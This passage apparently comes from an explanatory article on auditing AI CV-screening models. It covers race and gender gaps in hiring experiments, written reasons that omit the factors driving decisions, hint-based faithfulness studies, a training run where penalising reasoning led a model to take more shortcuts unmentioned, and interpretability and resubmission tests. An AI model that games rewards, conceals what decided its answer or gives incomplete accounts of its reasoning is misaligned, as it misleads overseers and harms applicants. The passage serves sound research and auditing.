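| The same, with reasoning and the 10% limit | Commercial models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 | The gap returned |

Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the 10% limit, so the researchers replaced it with an older version. Gaps reached 12 points across the experiments, and 15 for some combinations of model, context and instruction. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to explain their direction.

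Removing names from the CVs did not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers added a line to anonymised CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so this test alone does not prove that the models responded to race.

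The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. It did not test age, which was Jane's worry. Newer models have replaced the ones it used, so the gaps may now differ in size or direction. The finding that a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one will probably hold true for longer than the specific figures.

### What the written reasons left out

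Where the commercial models showed a statistically significant gap and gave written reasons, Karvonen and Marks searched those reasons for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender.

They then used Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, where Anthropic had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. In the setting they chose, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for female candidates. For 63 CVs, changing the name changed the decision, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. If the model mentioned either in 5% of such cases, the chance of finding no mention in 63 CVs would be about 4%.

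Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. In those cases the name had no effect, and the reasoning left nothing out. But chance would not produce a 10-point gap in one direction, so the name must have mattered in many of the others.

A stated reason can still be partly right. Suppose the model rejects a CV for too little cloud experience but accepts the same CV under another name. The lack of experience can't explain the difference, because both copies list the same experience. But it may have made the CV borderline, so that the name could change the decision. The stated reason would then be useful to the applicant as advice, but it wouldn't help show whether the employer had discriminated against her.

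### How often reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Hiring is a hard place to measure the faithfulness of stated reasons in general, because a name changes only some decisions. Researchers more often use hints. They put the same question to a model with and without a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the text mentions it:

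mention rate = switched answers whose text mentions the hint / all switched answers

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives results from two such studies. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they mentioned some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases. In a larger 2026 study of 12 open-weight models and six types of hint, the models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of cases in the answer they gave the user.

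This matters to a rejected applicant because an employer is more likely to share the answer than the pages of reasoning before it. The 87.5% is also probably too high, because the study matched keywords, which would count a passage that mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the reasoning cannot have affected it much. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is. In a separate 2026 experiment, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also mentions, researchers read models' internal activity and found that some reached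 an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

*Lie to Me* also reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, in a test that used only hints about what the user wanted to hear. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect the factors that matter. A model that writes nothing false about its decision may still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs monitorability, since an accurate paragraph about her work experience does not show what else affected the decision.

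Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task explains why the rate in the hiring experiment was zero, far below the rates for hints. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, but it can judge a CV without them and write a plausible justification for either decision. The instructions against bias may also have contributed, because a model that follows them in its wording but not in its decision will write about skills and leave race out.

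### A penalty that changed the wording

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

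*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

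If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the two changes together raised the number of unmentioned shortcuts from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

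This was a small run that was not part of any released model, and it did not involve hiring. But the same mechanism could easily affect a screening tool. If a developer penalised every mention of gender in the reasoning, the tool might produce explanations that never mention gender while the gap in interview rates stayed the same. No one has shown that this happened to the models in the hiring experiments.

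### Concepts as directions

Researchers can look for race or gender inside the network instead. At each layer, the outputs of the hidden units form a list of numbers called the activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Many concepts correspond to a direction in this space. To find the direction for gender, researchers take the average activations for texts about women and for texts about men and subtract one from the other. A new text's score for the concept is then

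score = h · u

Here h is the list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. People in this field use "features" for such concepts as well as for inputs such as income, so the concepts are called "internal features" here.

A direction usually involves many units, and the same unit can contribute to several directions. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that concepts share units when a network has more concepts to represent than it has units.

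Suppose two units have to represent programming, nursing and French, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A CV that mentions only nursing has activations (−0.5, 0.87). The first unit alone can't distinguish nursing from French, because French would also give it −0.5. But the CV's scores on the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and if we treat negative scores as zero, only nursing remains. A CV with both nursing and French has activations (−1, 0) and scores 0.5 on each, half what it would score on either if it mentioned that one alone. With all three, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0). Sharing units therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

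Nobody knows the directions in a real model beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns them from the activations:

a = max(0, Eh + c), ĥ = Da + e

The first step turns the activations h into a longer list a, with one entry per internal feature. The second rebuilds the activations from that list, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. E, D, c and e are what the autoencoder learns, by minimising

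‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes every entry in use, so the autoencoder learns to represent each text with only a few entries. Someone then reads the texts on which an entry is largest and names the entry.

That name is a guess about what the entry means, and the usual test is to change the entry and watch the model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. The researchers traced the drop to one internal feature linked to refusing requests, and turning that feature down restored accuracy to 93%. A test like this justifies much more confidence in a name such as "refusal" than a reader's impression does.

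Sparse autoencoders can miss concepts unpredictably, and their entries can be difficult to interpret (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An auditor who found no entry for gender therefore could not conclude that the model did not use gender. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that researchers need sparse autoencoders at all. In an informal essay, he argues that researchers misread their early examples of superposition, and that in image networks with better designs, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, auditors could study the units directly, but he calls his view a working hypothesis.

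### Editing out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks used plain differences between averages. They found one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, from a separate set of artificial scenarios, and adjusted each for how widely the units vary. While the model read a CV, they changed its activations v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The number b is halfway between the two groups' average scores. If one group averages 2 and the other 0, b is 1. An application that scores 1.8 and its copy that scores 0.3 both move to 1, while their components at right angles to u stay the same. The model can then no longer use the direction u to treat the two differently.

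The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios unrelated to those colleges. This second result is their strongest evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

The edit also lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, with the largest loss in the smallest Gemma model. In settings without bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that removed the direction completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

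The method could also be used to explain decisions, though Karvonen and Marks used it only to prevent bias. An employer could rerun a rejected application with the race direction neutralised. If the decision changed, the employer would have good reason to think that race had mattered, even if nobody could tell which line of the CV had revealed the applicant's race. A single changed decision would not be conclusive, because the method's side effects could also change the decision on a borderline CV.

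### Turning activations into text

Directions and named entries require somebody to decide what to look for or to interpret what turns up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a tool that describes activations in sentences. One copy of the language model receives a list of activations and writes a description. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

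share explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

A description with no information scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the description could leave out a detail that decided whether a borderline applicant was hired.

This score does not require the description to be readable or true. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of texts and by limiting how far the wording can drift during later training. Truth is harder to ensure, and the descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

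The tool can reveal inferences about a person that the model never writes down. Its descriptions mentioned users' gender and occupation when the model could infer them from context. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker, on weak evidence, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to find faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

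A description that mentions an applicant's gender would not by itself show that gender affected the decision. A model can infer gender from almost any CV with a first name, but may not use it in the decision. The researchers can test for an effect by editing the description. In a poem that the model was about to end with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The edit succeeded in about half of the attempts, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Because such edits often fail, a hiring decision that stayed the same after one would not show that gender had no effect.

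### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, and translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

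Lindsey's other reasons are directly relevant to the explanations a model gives for its decisions. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also increasingly need to investigate why a model did something unwanted, which often depends on what in the context led to its decision. A rejected applicant similarly wants to know what in her CV led to the rejection.

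Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team did so partly because adding a simple direction to a Claude model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. The hiring experiments fit this view, since using a difference between averages removed most of the gap without anyone understanding how the models judge CVs.

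An employer cannot buy a full explanation of a screening model today, and these two teams, which are among the best placed to produce one, are mainly working on something else. Their change of direction does not mean that networks can never be fully explained.

### Who can use these tools

Reading or editing a model's activations requires access to its weights. The developer of a commercial model has them, but an employer that pays to run CVs through the model normally receives only text. An employer that runs an open-weight model could do either if it hired somebody with the skill. The applicant typically has her own CV, a rejection and perhaps a sentence of explanation.

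Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publicly released trained versions of their tool for popular open-weight models, with a website for trying them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) links to an online demonstration of another tool, which lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. This second tool relies partly on layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Bley and colleagues applied to nearest neighbours. An applicant could paste her CV into either, but she would learn only how the model used there represents it. The employer may well use another model, and would in any case give it different instructions.

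### Sending the application again

Changing an application and resubmitting it requires no access to the model's weights. If changing only the name consistently changes the decision, the name mattered, regardless of the model's written reasons or activations. Karvonen and Marks used this test to establish that the written reasons were incomplete.

The test has to use the employer's own system, with its exact prompt. If an applicant gave a chatbot two copies of her CV at home and asked which candidates to interview, she would learn almost nothing about the employer's system from a reassuring result. The models in the 2025 experiments passed a simple test like that, but showed gaps of up to 12 points once the prompt included a careers page or an instruction to select the top 10%.

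Detecting the effect of a name may also take many runs. Suppose the system accepts an applicant's CV 55% of the time under one name and 45% under another. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so the gap doesn't reach twice its standard error until n is 200. An employer could do the 400 runs cheaply, but the applicant can't apply for the same job 400 times.

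An audit of the whole system does not answer her question either. If, out of 100 CVs, the model accepts 20 only under a Black name and 10 only under a White name, the acceptance rates differ by 10 percentage points, but the name decided the outcome for 30 CVs. The difference could even be zero while the name decided many cases, if equal numbers went each way. The applicant therefore needs a test on her own CV, although a regulator can work with the average.

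Someone also has to guess what to change. A test that swaps names would have missed the effect of the colleges. A stated reason or a description of the activations is less reliable evidence, but it can suggest what to try. The repeated test then shows whether the suggestion was right, though not why the model treats that detail as it does.

An applicant who is legally entitled to an explanation could therefore ask for more than the reason the model generates. If that reason is a lack of cloud experience, the employer can test it by adding the experience to her CV and running the model again, then restoring the original CV and changing only the name. If adding the experience makes no difference but changing the name gets her an interview, the reason the employer gave her was wrong.
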